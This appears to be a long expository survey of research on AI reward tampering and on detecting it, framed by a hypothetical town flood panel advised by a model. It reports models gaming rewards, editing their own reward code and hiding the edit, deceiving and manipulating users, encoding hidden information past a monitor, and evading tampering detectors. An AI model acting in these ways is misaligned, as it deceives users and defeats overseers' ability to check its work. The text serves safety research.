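| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

This detector has an AUROC of 0.936 but still misses almost a third of the tampering. That share is a rough conversion from the AUROC, because it assumes that ratings follow bell curves and real ratings may not.

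### Altered sensors and records

In 2023, Roger and colleagues built four sets of test cases for detecting tampered measurements. Each case described actions in text or code and included several yes-or-no measurements of whether the actions had succeeded.

| Test cases | Real success | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Short programs | A diamond is still in a simulated vault | Shine, hardness and the vault's printed contents |
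| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The money is in the bank | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the list of transactions |
| Rewritten texts | The original text meets a certain condition | Three features that the rewriting should then have added |
| Programming exercises | The program is correct | Five to ten tests |

Some of the cases were "trusted", meaning people could understand the actions well enough to know the measurements were right. In the "untrusted" cases, every measurement might indicate success when the actions had failed. The detector had to separate these faked successes from real ones without labelled examples of a fake. The researchers used the true answers only to score the detectors and to train a comparison model that showed what was achievable.

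The most successful method used failed tampering. If an AI tampers successfully with only two of three sensors, the readings disagree, which never happens in the trusted cases. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to tell the disagreeing cases from the trusted ones. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. They then applied the probe to cases where every measurement indicated success, hoping that complete tampering would resemble failed tampering inside the model.

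Another probe was trained to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the assumption that faked successes would look stranger than real ones. A third method first removed any simple signal in the activations of whether all the measurements had indicated success, so that what the probe then learned from the trusted cases was more likely to be about the diamond than the sensors.

On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how well they did. In one passage, none came near the comparison model, while in a summary, all four came close. On the stories, the probe based on failed tampering did best but was far from perfect, while the comparison model was almost never wrong. That probe also beat the baselines on the rewritten texts. On the programming exercises, no method beat the simplest baseline.

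The stories were difficult because some of the AIs in them really did earn the money, but by hacking or forgery, and in other stories an outsider tampered with the audit to make the AI look like a failure. A detector that only looked for wrongdoing would have flagged the wrong cases. Detectors trained only on the simple, trusted stories sometimes did worse than guessing.

The weak results on the last two sets have at least two possible explanations. The methods start from a model that can predict the measurements, and these models predicted individual measurements less well for the rewritten texts (AUROC 0.84) and the programming exercises (0.77) than for the vault (0.97) and the stories (0.92). The last two sets also contained no cases in which a failed attempt left strong evidence. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether their methods were at fault or the test cases were unrealistic.

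This work applies fairly directly to the forged spreadsheet, which would probably disagree with the ballots or with a recording of the vote.

This method is harder to apply to the campaign against the doubters. The town could treat each resident's score as a separate measurement and look for disagreement, but residents, unlike three working sensors on one diamond, disagree about farmland even when nobody has interfered with them. A successful campaign might even make them agree more than usual. The town could still build a trusted set from panels advised by a copy of the model that had never trained on a panel's scores. The town would then know that training on those scores had not shaped the advice, but it would not know whether the verdicts were right.

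### Unusual reasoning inside a model

A detector can also look for signs that a model reached its answer in an unusual way. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to switch between sound and faulty reasoning depending on which character's name appeared in the question. With 16 names, the models learned to answer as well as they could, and with another 16 they learned to use an unreliable rule of thumb. The questions covered subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and whether a text was positive or negative.

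The detectors learned what normal processing looked like from easy questions with names from the sound group. The test used hard questions with new names from both groups. This setup imitates the position of a developer who can check a model's work on easy tasks and wants a warning when something changes on hard ones.

One standard method measures how far the activations lie from their average on the trusted questions, relative to how much they usually vary. A deviation of 5 is unusual for an activation that normally varies by about 1, but not for one that normally varies by about 10. The best method also used the test questions, without labels, to find directions in which the activations varied more than they had on the trusted questions. It reached an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Methods that did not use the test questions averaged at most 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762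 on Llama.

The town could use the better method if it waited for many panels to finish and then examined them together. It would have to rely on the weaker methods to stop tampering the first time it happened.

The scores behind these averages varied widely between tasks. On addition, the best detector separated the two kinds of reasoning perfectly in both models. On judging whether a text was positive, the best detectors reached only 0.760 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, and the average detector did no better than guessing. On city populations, the best result was 0.987 for Mistral and 0.581 for Llama, but the population questions were unintentionally flawed because the correct answers to the easy and hard ones were distributed very differently. Johnston and colleagues picked the best detector for each task after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably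 do worse.

More encouragingly, the detectors did not depend on wrong answers. On Mistral, the best method scored 0.926 on questions where the sound and faulty reasoning led to the same answer, compared with 0.964 where they led to different ones. This kind of detector is meant to catch a model reaching a familiar answer in an unfamiliar way.

Adding more detectors may not help much. Several methods that relied on activations succeeded and failed in almost the same places, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. A method that estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer had a correlation of only 0.60 with one of them, but simply combining the two did not improve the results.

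Llama was the more capable of the two models and the harder to monitor. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Johnston and colleagues note that earlier research found the opposite, that larger models made detection easier.

Even the best average would leave investigators with many false alarms. If one panel in 100 involved tampering, and a detector caught 69% of it and flagged 5% of honest work, about seven in eight alarms would be false.

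### Detecting a habit that comes with quality

The detector that Hahm and colleagues propose also looks inside the model, but for a different pattern. In their experiment, a model's better answers showed an irrelevant habit, so training on judges' choices strengthened that habit. If a prompt triggers the habit, the model's answers should fall into two distinct groups, and the reward model should score the group with the habit higher.

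To test for this, the researchers had the model write 512 answers to each of 200 prompts. For each prompt, they used half of the answers to find the direction in the activations that best separated high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones, then checked whether the other half formed two clusters along that direction. At a strict threshold, the test flagged 50 prompts for the model with the habit and two for an ordinary model. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", the trigger they had planted.

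The test is therefore quite good at showing that something is wrong with a model, and might even help to find the trigger. It is much worse at picking out the affected prompts, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a false-alarm rate of 56%. On the bell-curve assumption, such a detector would catch about 86% of the affected cases, which is above the 73.6% needed to deter tampering when honest work scores 0.6.

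Detectors of this kind reveal little about deliberation. They examine the model, and there is no equivalent test for whether a resident is weighing reasons or has given up. They also look for a contrast between two modes of behaviour, but a model trained on many panels' scores might have only one, in which it always chose whatever would persuade these residents. Developers could compare its activations with those of an earlier copy, but training also changes activations for harmless reasons, such as when the model learns to explain rivers better.

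### Influence on people

Williams and colleagues come closer to the panel's problem because they had an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, read conversations and decide whether a chatbot had behaved harmfully towards a simulated user. The judge recognised overt harm well, such as encouraging a dangerous wish or agreeing with an extreme political view, but it often missed subtler influence in the conversations about bookings and risky decisions.

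The researchers let the AI judge see the error messages that users could not see, and told it explicitly that hiding such errors counted as deception. Neither step helped much, so missing information does not explain the judge's misses on bookings.

Whether a message is harmful can also depend on who receives it. On milder subjects, such as overeating or overspending, the AI judge counted encouragement as harmful only if it knew that the user was gullible. Williams and colleagues estimate that, without this information, their measure of harm could not exceed about 90% even for a chatbot that always behaved badly. A detector for the flood panel would have the same difficulty. "Many of your neighbours see this differently" is harmless to a confident resident but may drive away one who is about to stop attending.

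Public tests were worse than the AI judge at detecting the harmful behaviour. Mixing standard safety data into the chatbot's training improved its test results but did little to reduce harmful advice, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. Before this training, the chatbot produced at least one toxic completion for 12% of the prompts in a toxicity test. After training on users' ratings together with safety data, the figure was 4%, although the chatbot still gave harmful advice in the conversations it had trained on. A developer who relied on the test would have concluded that the chatbot had become safer.

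Tests in a related setting might detect more. A chatbot trained only on conversations about risky decisions also deceived users about bookings. Simulated users rated its booking conversations 7.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.9 for the original chatbot's. So the bad behaviour spread to new situations, but the public tests did not cover those situations. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers may have to inspect conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually cannot do.

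These conversations were short, and the AI judge could read each one in full. Over a month of deliberation, no single message may look harmful, and the evidence may be that a resident has stopped asking questions. A detector would need the attendance records and every message sent to each person. It could not rely on residents to report the problem, since participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at noticing when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

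### When the detector affects training

A tampering penalty makes the detector part of the training, so the important question is how well it works on a model that has trained under it. Williams and colleagues tested something close to this by having the AI judge screen conversations before the chatbot learned from them. They tried four versions:

- The AI judge received a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour.
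- It received a written set of principles to apply.
- It rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded conversations rated above 2.
- The researchers kept flagged conversations and used them as examples of what not to do.

The last version most resembles a tampering penalty, because it counts a flagged conversation against the behaviour instead of just removing it from the data. None of the four was clearly best. Screening often reduced harmful behaviour, but the benefits of the stricter rating and the negative examples were not additive when the two were combined.

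Screening conversations with an AI judge failed in two ways. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the judge removed most of the harmful material, but the chatbot still became harmful. It learned from borderline conversations that the judge had considered acceptable, and its behaviour then became more harmful than the behaviour in those conversations. In the booking conversations, screening could stop the most obvious deception, but subtler influence replaced it, which the judge was worse at recognising.

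The first failure shows that a detector can be right about nearly every case it examines and still not control what the model learns. In most settings, the AI judge ended up rejecting a large share of the conversations, so developers who tracked that share would have seen that the chatbot was getting worse. Developers who looked only at the conversations that passed might have missed it.

Hahm and colleagues tried remedies that do not require identifying the unwanted habit. In place of the ordinary reward model, they trained their model against each of three reward models designed to resist irrelevant features. The table shows the share of answers with the habit, which began at about 19%, and how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's. A rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

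| Reward model | Design | Answers with the habit | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | Averages several reward models | 100% | Above 90% |
| RRM | Uses extra data to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones | Up to 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | Limits the information it uses about each answer | Up to 59% | 64% |

The designs that limited the habit also prevented most of the improvement in quality. When the researchers used the reward models only to pick the best of several answers, the habit became more common with all three.

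Repeating the process gave a similar result. In each round, the researchers collected new comparisons from the latest trained model, fitted a new reward model to the old and new data, and trained the original model again. By the fifth round the habit spread much more slowly, but quality also improved more slowly. The habit's spread slowed because the latest model used it in nearly every answer and the new comparisons no longer favoured it.

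Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a test of whether correcting mild misbehaviour prevents more serious misbehaviour. Researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, starting with flattering users' political views. They then gave it access to code that appeared to set its own reward, which it had not seen in training. The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those 45 it also hid the change. A model that had not been trained to cheat never altered its reward in 100,000 trials.

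Training the model not to flatter reduced the tampering substantially but did not eliminate it. General harmlessness training made no significant difference. The set-up was artificial because the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training and gave it a private space to plan. Anthropic made no claim about how often ordinary models would behave this way.

The model altered the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. Even at that low rate, about one in eight batches of 96 attempts would include one that altered the reward, and developers who trained on the highest-scoring attempt in each batch could reinforce the tampering.

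### Why test results overstate a detector's accuracy

A detector's score on a fixed test set is an average over the kinds of tampering its designers included, in the proportions they chose. Training shifts the AI's tampering towards the kinds the detector misses, so the detection rate falls even if the detector doesn't change.

Suppose that 95% of the tampering in a test set is crude and 5% is subtle. The detector catches crude tampering 95% of the time and subtle tampering 10% of the time, so its overall detection rate is about 91%. Both kinds would get a flood plan 0.9 if the detector missed them. With the penalty, the average scores are:

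crude: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045

subtle: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

If the model starts with the same mix of tampering as the test set, ideal training with β at 0.1 raises the subtle share from 5% to about 99%, so the detection rate falls from 91% to 11%. Subtle tampering then earns more than the 0.665 that honest upstream storage earns if the detector flags 5% of honest work. The test result would have led the developers to expect tampering to earn only about 0.08 and to conclude that the penalty was more than strong enough.

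A detector that is perfect on arithmetic but no better than guessing on other subjects may still have a respectable average score across tasks. Training would reward tampering on those other subjects, however high the average is.

Test sets can also contain accidental clues. In an earlier version of the test that Johnston and colleagues used, one name always appeared with sound reasoning and another with faulty reasoning. When they added more names, the detector they compared did worse or no better on all but one task, which supports their suspicion that it had been responding partly to the names. Nothing in training would lead a model to keep supplying such a clue.

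Neither the vault experiments nor the tests of sound and faulty reasoning gave a model any incentive to avoid detection. Roger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests on systems that have an incentive to avoid actions a detector would flag. Their scores, like those of Johnston and colleagues, are best read as estimates of how well a detector would work at the start of training, before the model has learned to avoid detection.

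Developers can get a more realistic estimate of the detector's accuracy by testing it on new cases from the latest version of the model. They can also keep a second detector out of training and use it only to check the first. This works best if the two rely on different evidence, because they are then less likely to miss the same cases.

The town's most direct check would be to investigate a random sample of unflagged panels thoroughly, with full logs and interviews. If 100 such investigations found no tampering, the town could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of unflagged panels involved tampering its investigators could recognise. At one panel a month, the town would need more than eight years to collect 100, and the model would have changed many times by then.

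## Training designs that remove the reason to tamper

A detector can be almost perfect before training and still fail once a model trains against it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a tampering penalty in REALab, the simulator in which agents collect apples and can push the blocks that store their reward. They trained a neural network to recognise tampering, and it detected every episode of tampering by an agent that was not in its training data. They then trained a new agent with a penalty that grew with the detector's tampering score, and they ended the episode if the score passed 50%.

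The new agent learned to spin between two blocks and move each one a little at a time. In 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the cutoff. It tampered in 84% of episodes overall, compared with 78% for an agent trained without the penalty, a difference well within the normal variation between runs.

Other designs change the training so that tampering earns no reward even when nobody notices it. Some remove the reward for a long campaign of tampering but not for a single persuasive answer, and some work only for forecasts.

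### Judging an action the model didn't take

Normally a judge scores the action a model takes, so an action that corrupts the judge raises its own score. In decoupled approval, the model draws two actions independently, using the same probabilities. It carries out the first, the judge scores the second, and training changes only the probability of the second.

Suppose a model advising the flood panel is equally likely to explain the river or pester the doubters. An undisturbed judge would give the explanation 0.6 and the pestering 0.3, but pestering adds 0.4 to the next score.

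| Action | Undisturbed score | Judge scores the action taken | Decoupled, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pester | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

With decoupling, both averages rise by 0.2, because the model has pestered the judge half the time whichever action the judge is scoring, so the explanation keeps its lead of 0.3. Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds generally if tampering adds the same amount to every score. On average, training then changes the model exactly as it would with honest scores.

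The design also needs judges to score each action for its long-run consequences, so that the model can learn from that score and ignore later ones. The table shows the results on REALab's main task, where the two approval methods used policy gradients.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with the tampering penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
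| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Training agents on approval of their own actions accounted for most of the reduction in tampering. These agents tampered when they came across a block on the way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for one. Decoupling removed most of the rest, and the final rate of 6% matches that of an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

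The judge in these experiments was a neural network that had learned from the true rewards, and training took roughly 100 million steps. People could not give that much feedback, and they would also have to score actions without seeing anyone carry them out.

The assumption that tampering raises every score equally is a bigger problem for the flood panel. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise only their own scores. Persuasion often works this way, since an argument for embankments raises the score for embankments rather than for every plan. Suppose the model argues for embankments with probability p, and the panel then gives them 0.9 instead of 0.6. Upstream storage gets 0.7 in either case. With decoupling, embankments score 0.6 + 0.3p on average, so training would discourage the argument when p is below one third and reinforce it when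 p is higher.

### Judging each step in advance

Standard reinforcement learning credits an early action with rewards that arrive later, which is why a long campaign against the doubters can pay. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut that link. Their method, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step on two things:

standard: reward now + all later rewards

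MONA: reward now + an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be

The model can still learn long plans if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer when the model takes it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the model then has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's estimate of the current step.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares its method with standard training in three tasks. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods scored steps in the same way and differed only in whether the scores for later steps affected training on earlier ones.

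In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which was scored by how many of those tests it passed. An AI judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With standard training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then programs that did little more than pass them. These programs scored highly but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the model got lower scores but wrote better programs. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to have much left to learn.

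In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

With standard training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone. It wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. For an English applicant with the same figures, it wrote that the narrow margin needed careful consideration, then used that tone as a reason to reject her. The monitor detected almost none of this, giving penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the standard model's performance dropped sharply,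 but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still hid this information, so the monitor may not have taught it to do so. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

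The third task was a small grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a block going in, so an agent that obstructs the camera can score twice. The MONA agent didn't obstruct the camera, while agents that planned further ahead did. But when the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, agents needed to plan further ahead to do the task well.

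### What the overseer may look at

MONA's protection depends on where the overseer's estimate comes from. In another version of the loan task, the researchers replaced the estimate with the result of a trial. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and the summary received the same reward as the decision. The model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through the tone of the summary.

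The town would face the same difficulty if it scored each message by how the panel was likely to vote afterwards. Wearing down a doubter would score well because it does raise the vote, and a better forecaster would make this worse. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders in a prediction market might likewise spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning the trick. The overseer has to judge whether a message would help residents understand the plan, without seeing how they reacted to it.

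MONA limits what a model can learn. In a 2016 game of Go, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer judging moves in advance would probably have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could usually detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

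A model can still do better than its overseer. If the overseer estimates how well an expert would do after each possible step, a model that always picks the best step will do at least as well as the expert.

MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into one step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognised the tests and returned the expected answers. A flattering reply to a resident is also a one-step trick. Shorter steps are easier to check, so the town could score individual messages instead of a week of conversation, but a short message can still be persuasive.

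### Goals the model can't change

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* is about systems that learn their goal while pursuing it. Its running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as settling the matter. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1, so the child would do better if the parent said "banker".

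The paper defines two properties of such a learning process. It is *unriggable* if nothing the learner does can change the goal it will end up with on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the learner's control determine the right goal, so that the learner's actions can only reveal it. What the parents would say determines which properties the child's process has:

| What the parents would say | What choosing a parent does | Property |
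|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with banker and doctor equally likely | Reveals the answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Banker or doctor at random, independently of each other | May change the answer but not the odds | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

In the last case the child isn't really learning anything. The child would still ask the mother even if asking took away 1 point in either career, because 9 points is better than 1.

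Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it gets the reward when its opponent wins. The chance that a white win is rewarded is 50% whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the program swaps because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

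A system may also avoid learning its goal. In one simulation, both parents would say "doctor", but an agent that had asked neither counted each career at half its value. It pursued the banker's money without asking and expected a score of 4.9. Under the goal it would have learned from either parent, it scored −0.1. A model that expected the residents to object to a plan could gain in the same way by not consulting them.

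The paper proposes defining the goal by what would have happened without the system. If developers tell a system to pursue whatever goal someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. Tampering with the envelope achieves nothing if the system must instead pursue the goal that person would have written had the developers never switched it on.

The town could similarly score plans by the priorities residents would have had if the model had never spoken to them. Neither a month of messages nor one brilliant speech could change that standard. But somebody would still have to apply it to the plan, and a false map could mislead them. The score would also ignore anything the residents learned about their own priorities from the discussion. The paper accepts that a process that lets people revise a goal while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable, and a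 panel that meets to reconsider its views is such a process.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

The same idea works more neatly for forecasts, because they can be checked against events. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a "counterfactual oracle", which earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, it gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down before anyone reads the answer. Manipulating readers therefore earns the oracle nothing, and its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

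In a small experiment, a neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on read ones, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody read the forecast.

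Suppose 40% of flood panels would approve the embankments if they heard no forecast. The oracle forecasts 40%, and if the panel hears this, its chance of approving is 44% by the earlier formula. The forecast is therefore off by 4 points, compared with 20 points for the forecasts of 0% and 100% that squared error rewarded. This kind of error is welcome in warnings, because a town that hears an accurate flood forecast can act to reduce the damage.

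The oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the system hides one answer in 100, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. It also needs questions whose answers a machine can score without showing them to anyone. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer is hidden. If people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first will predict a world in which they have read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

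The oracle can't help with scoring flood plans, because the panel has to read them. A second design from Armstrong and O'Rourke is more useful here. It restricts the system to a short list of answers that people already consider safe. The model could choose from plans drawn up by engineers and write nothing itself, which would leave it very little room to persuade anyone. But it could not propose a new plan or explain its choice.

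### Setting forecasters against each other

A town could also ask a model what would happen under each plan and then choose the plan with the best forecast. This stops a forecast from changing the outcome once the town has picked a plan, but the model can still influence which plan the town picks. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives an example from earlier research with two actions, one with a 50% chance of a good result and the other with a 25% chance. Honest forecasts lead people to choose the first action, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69 under the logarithmic rule, where higher scores are better. If the forecaster falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, people choose the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56.

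The proposed solution uses at least two forecasters and gives each its own score minus the average score of the others. An easier question raises every forecaster's score equally, so steering people towards it gains nothing. The decision-maker also has to believe the most favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster lies about the first action and the other is honest, people still choose that action, and the liar's expected score is 0.22 below the honest forecaster's. If both lie, either one could gain 0.22 by telling the truth.

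The main theorem shows that when all forecasters know the true probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by being the only one to change its answers. In every equilibrium, people choose the action they would prefer if they knew those probabilities, and every forecaster is honest about that action. A second theorem shows that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Such rules are attractive because nobody has to tell the forecasters which outcomes are good.

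A toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes deliberately let training exploit a forecast's effect on the decision. With ordinary scoring, forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate, but accuracy across all the actions rose and then fell. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. When the two competing forecasts differed slightly, it did so faster than training in which the model had no influence over the decision.

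Competition works here because the outcome decides both scores. If two models wrote rival flood plans and the panel scored them, each could still gain by winning over the panel or disparaging the other's plan. The embankment model, for example, could turn its deficit of 0.1 against upstream storage into a lead of 0.2 by wearing down the doubters. The town would do better to have the models forecast the damage and cost of each plan and let the residents choose, although it might be decades before a serious flood tested the forecasts.

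### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* sets out a design from LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A language model normally learns to continue whatever people wrote, including their boasts and lies. LawZero would first convert each training text into a record that a particular person or organisation made a claim, and reserve plain statements of fact for things like direct measurements and proofs. The predictor then learns to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, given all the records.

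Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data, and they must not choose between versions of it according to what happened after they released one. No version therefore gets a reward for the effects of its answers. Separate code withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of harm.

The central safety claim is an upper limit:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

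Developers could group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were 1 in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors.

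The argument doesn't cover harm that a single bad answer could cause, honest mistakes, misuse, or questions designed to fool the predictor. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the data to steer the result. LawZero has specified what the conversion of texts must achieve but has not supplied a finished method. The predictor would also have to be trained from scratch, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate people.

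Later training runs may use records of what happened after an earlier predictor was released, so that predictor's influence on events could affect its successors through the data. No run would reward this influence, but over repeated retraining it could still lead to self-fulfilling forecasts.

The flood panel could use such a predictor to detect tampering, by asking how likely it is that the model's messages wore down the doubters. The model that writes the plans would then train against the predictor's answers and might find messages that the predictor misjudges. LawZero's argument doesn't cover that case.

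### Judges outside the future they judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* proposes a different way to protect the judges, which is to have each possible future evaluated by people who are not living in it. If a plan would make everyone in that future enthusiastic about it, the evaluators would treat that enthusiasm as only one more fact to assess.

Before the model contacts the residents, the town could ask them to judge a forecast of the coming month, much as people judge the predicted camera picture in the vault example. If the forecast showed the doubters giving up and the rest approving the embankments, the residents could reject that course of action. The model would gain nothing from the later panel's approval.

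The evaluators then depend on an honest account of the future. *Eliciting latent knowledge* explains why this is hard to train. Suppose developers add a "reporter" to the prediction model that answers questions about what is happening, and train it on cases that people understand. One possible reporter translates the prediction model's information into human terms. Another predicts what a person would believe after seeing the same picture. Both give the same answers in every case that people judge correctly, so those cases can't be used to distinguish them. When a clever robbery leaves the picture unchanged, the first reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the second answers that it is safe. If people made mistakes in the training cases, the second reporter fits the data better.

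The second kind of reporter would give the town an account of the month that looked fine to anyone who trusted the meeting records. If the account included the model's arguments for its plan, those arguments could persuade the evaluators directly.

### Using the designs with a penalty

The table compares how these designs would affect the model that writes flood plans. The last column shows how each would fit with the tampering penalty.

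| Design | Reward for a month-long campaign | Reward for one persuasive answer | Use with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | Mostly removed | Removed only if the answer raises all scores equally | Yes |
| MONA | Removed | Remains | Yes, on each message |
| Goal fixed without the model | Removed | Removed, unless the answer misleads people about the plan | Yes, with a check for misleading |
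| Unread forecasts | Not suitable for plans | Not suitable for plans | For a separate forecaster |
| Zero-sum forecasters | Not suitable for rival plans | Not suitable for rival plans | For separate forecasters |
| LawZero's predictor | Remains for the planning model | Remains for the planning model | As the detector |
| Outside evaluators | Removed, if the forecast is honest | Remains if they read the model's arguments | Yes, to protect the evaluators |

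Under MONA, the town would have to give the zero to the offending messages themselves. In standard training, a zero at the end of the month lowers the value of every step that led to it. MONA doesn't pass later scores back to earlier steps, so the same zero would leave the early messages to the doubters unpunished.

In return, the detector would not need to catch as much tampering. Suppose honest work scores 0.6, the false-alarm rate is 5% and a month-long campaign could raise the score to 0.9. The break-even condition for the penalty then requires the detector to catch more than 37% of such campaigns. If the model can gain only from a single message that raises the score to 0.65, the threshold falls to the 12% calculated earlier for mild flattery. If a design removed the gain completely, the detector would only have to flag tampering more often than it flagged honest work.

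A penalty is still useful in that case, because a model may tamper for reasons that this training didn't create. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA removes a reward for bad behaviour without guaranteeing good behaviour. A model might carry over a habit from earlier training or find a trick by accident.

Uesato and colleagues have some direct evidence for combining the two approaches. When they used their detector on the agent whose reward could not be altered, it tampered in 2% of episodes instead of 6%, and its average reward hardly changed, from 14.8 to 14.4. The same detector had failed against an agent that could gain from evading it.
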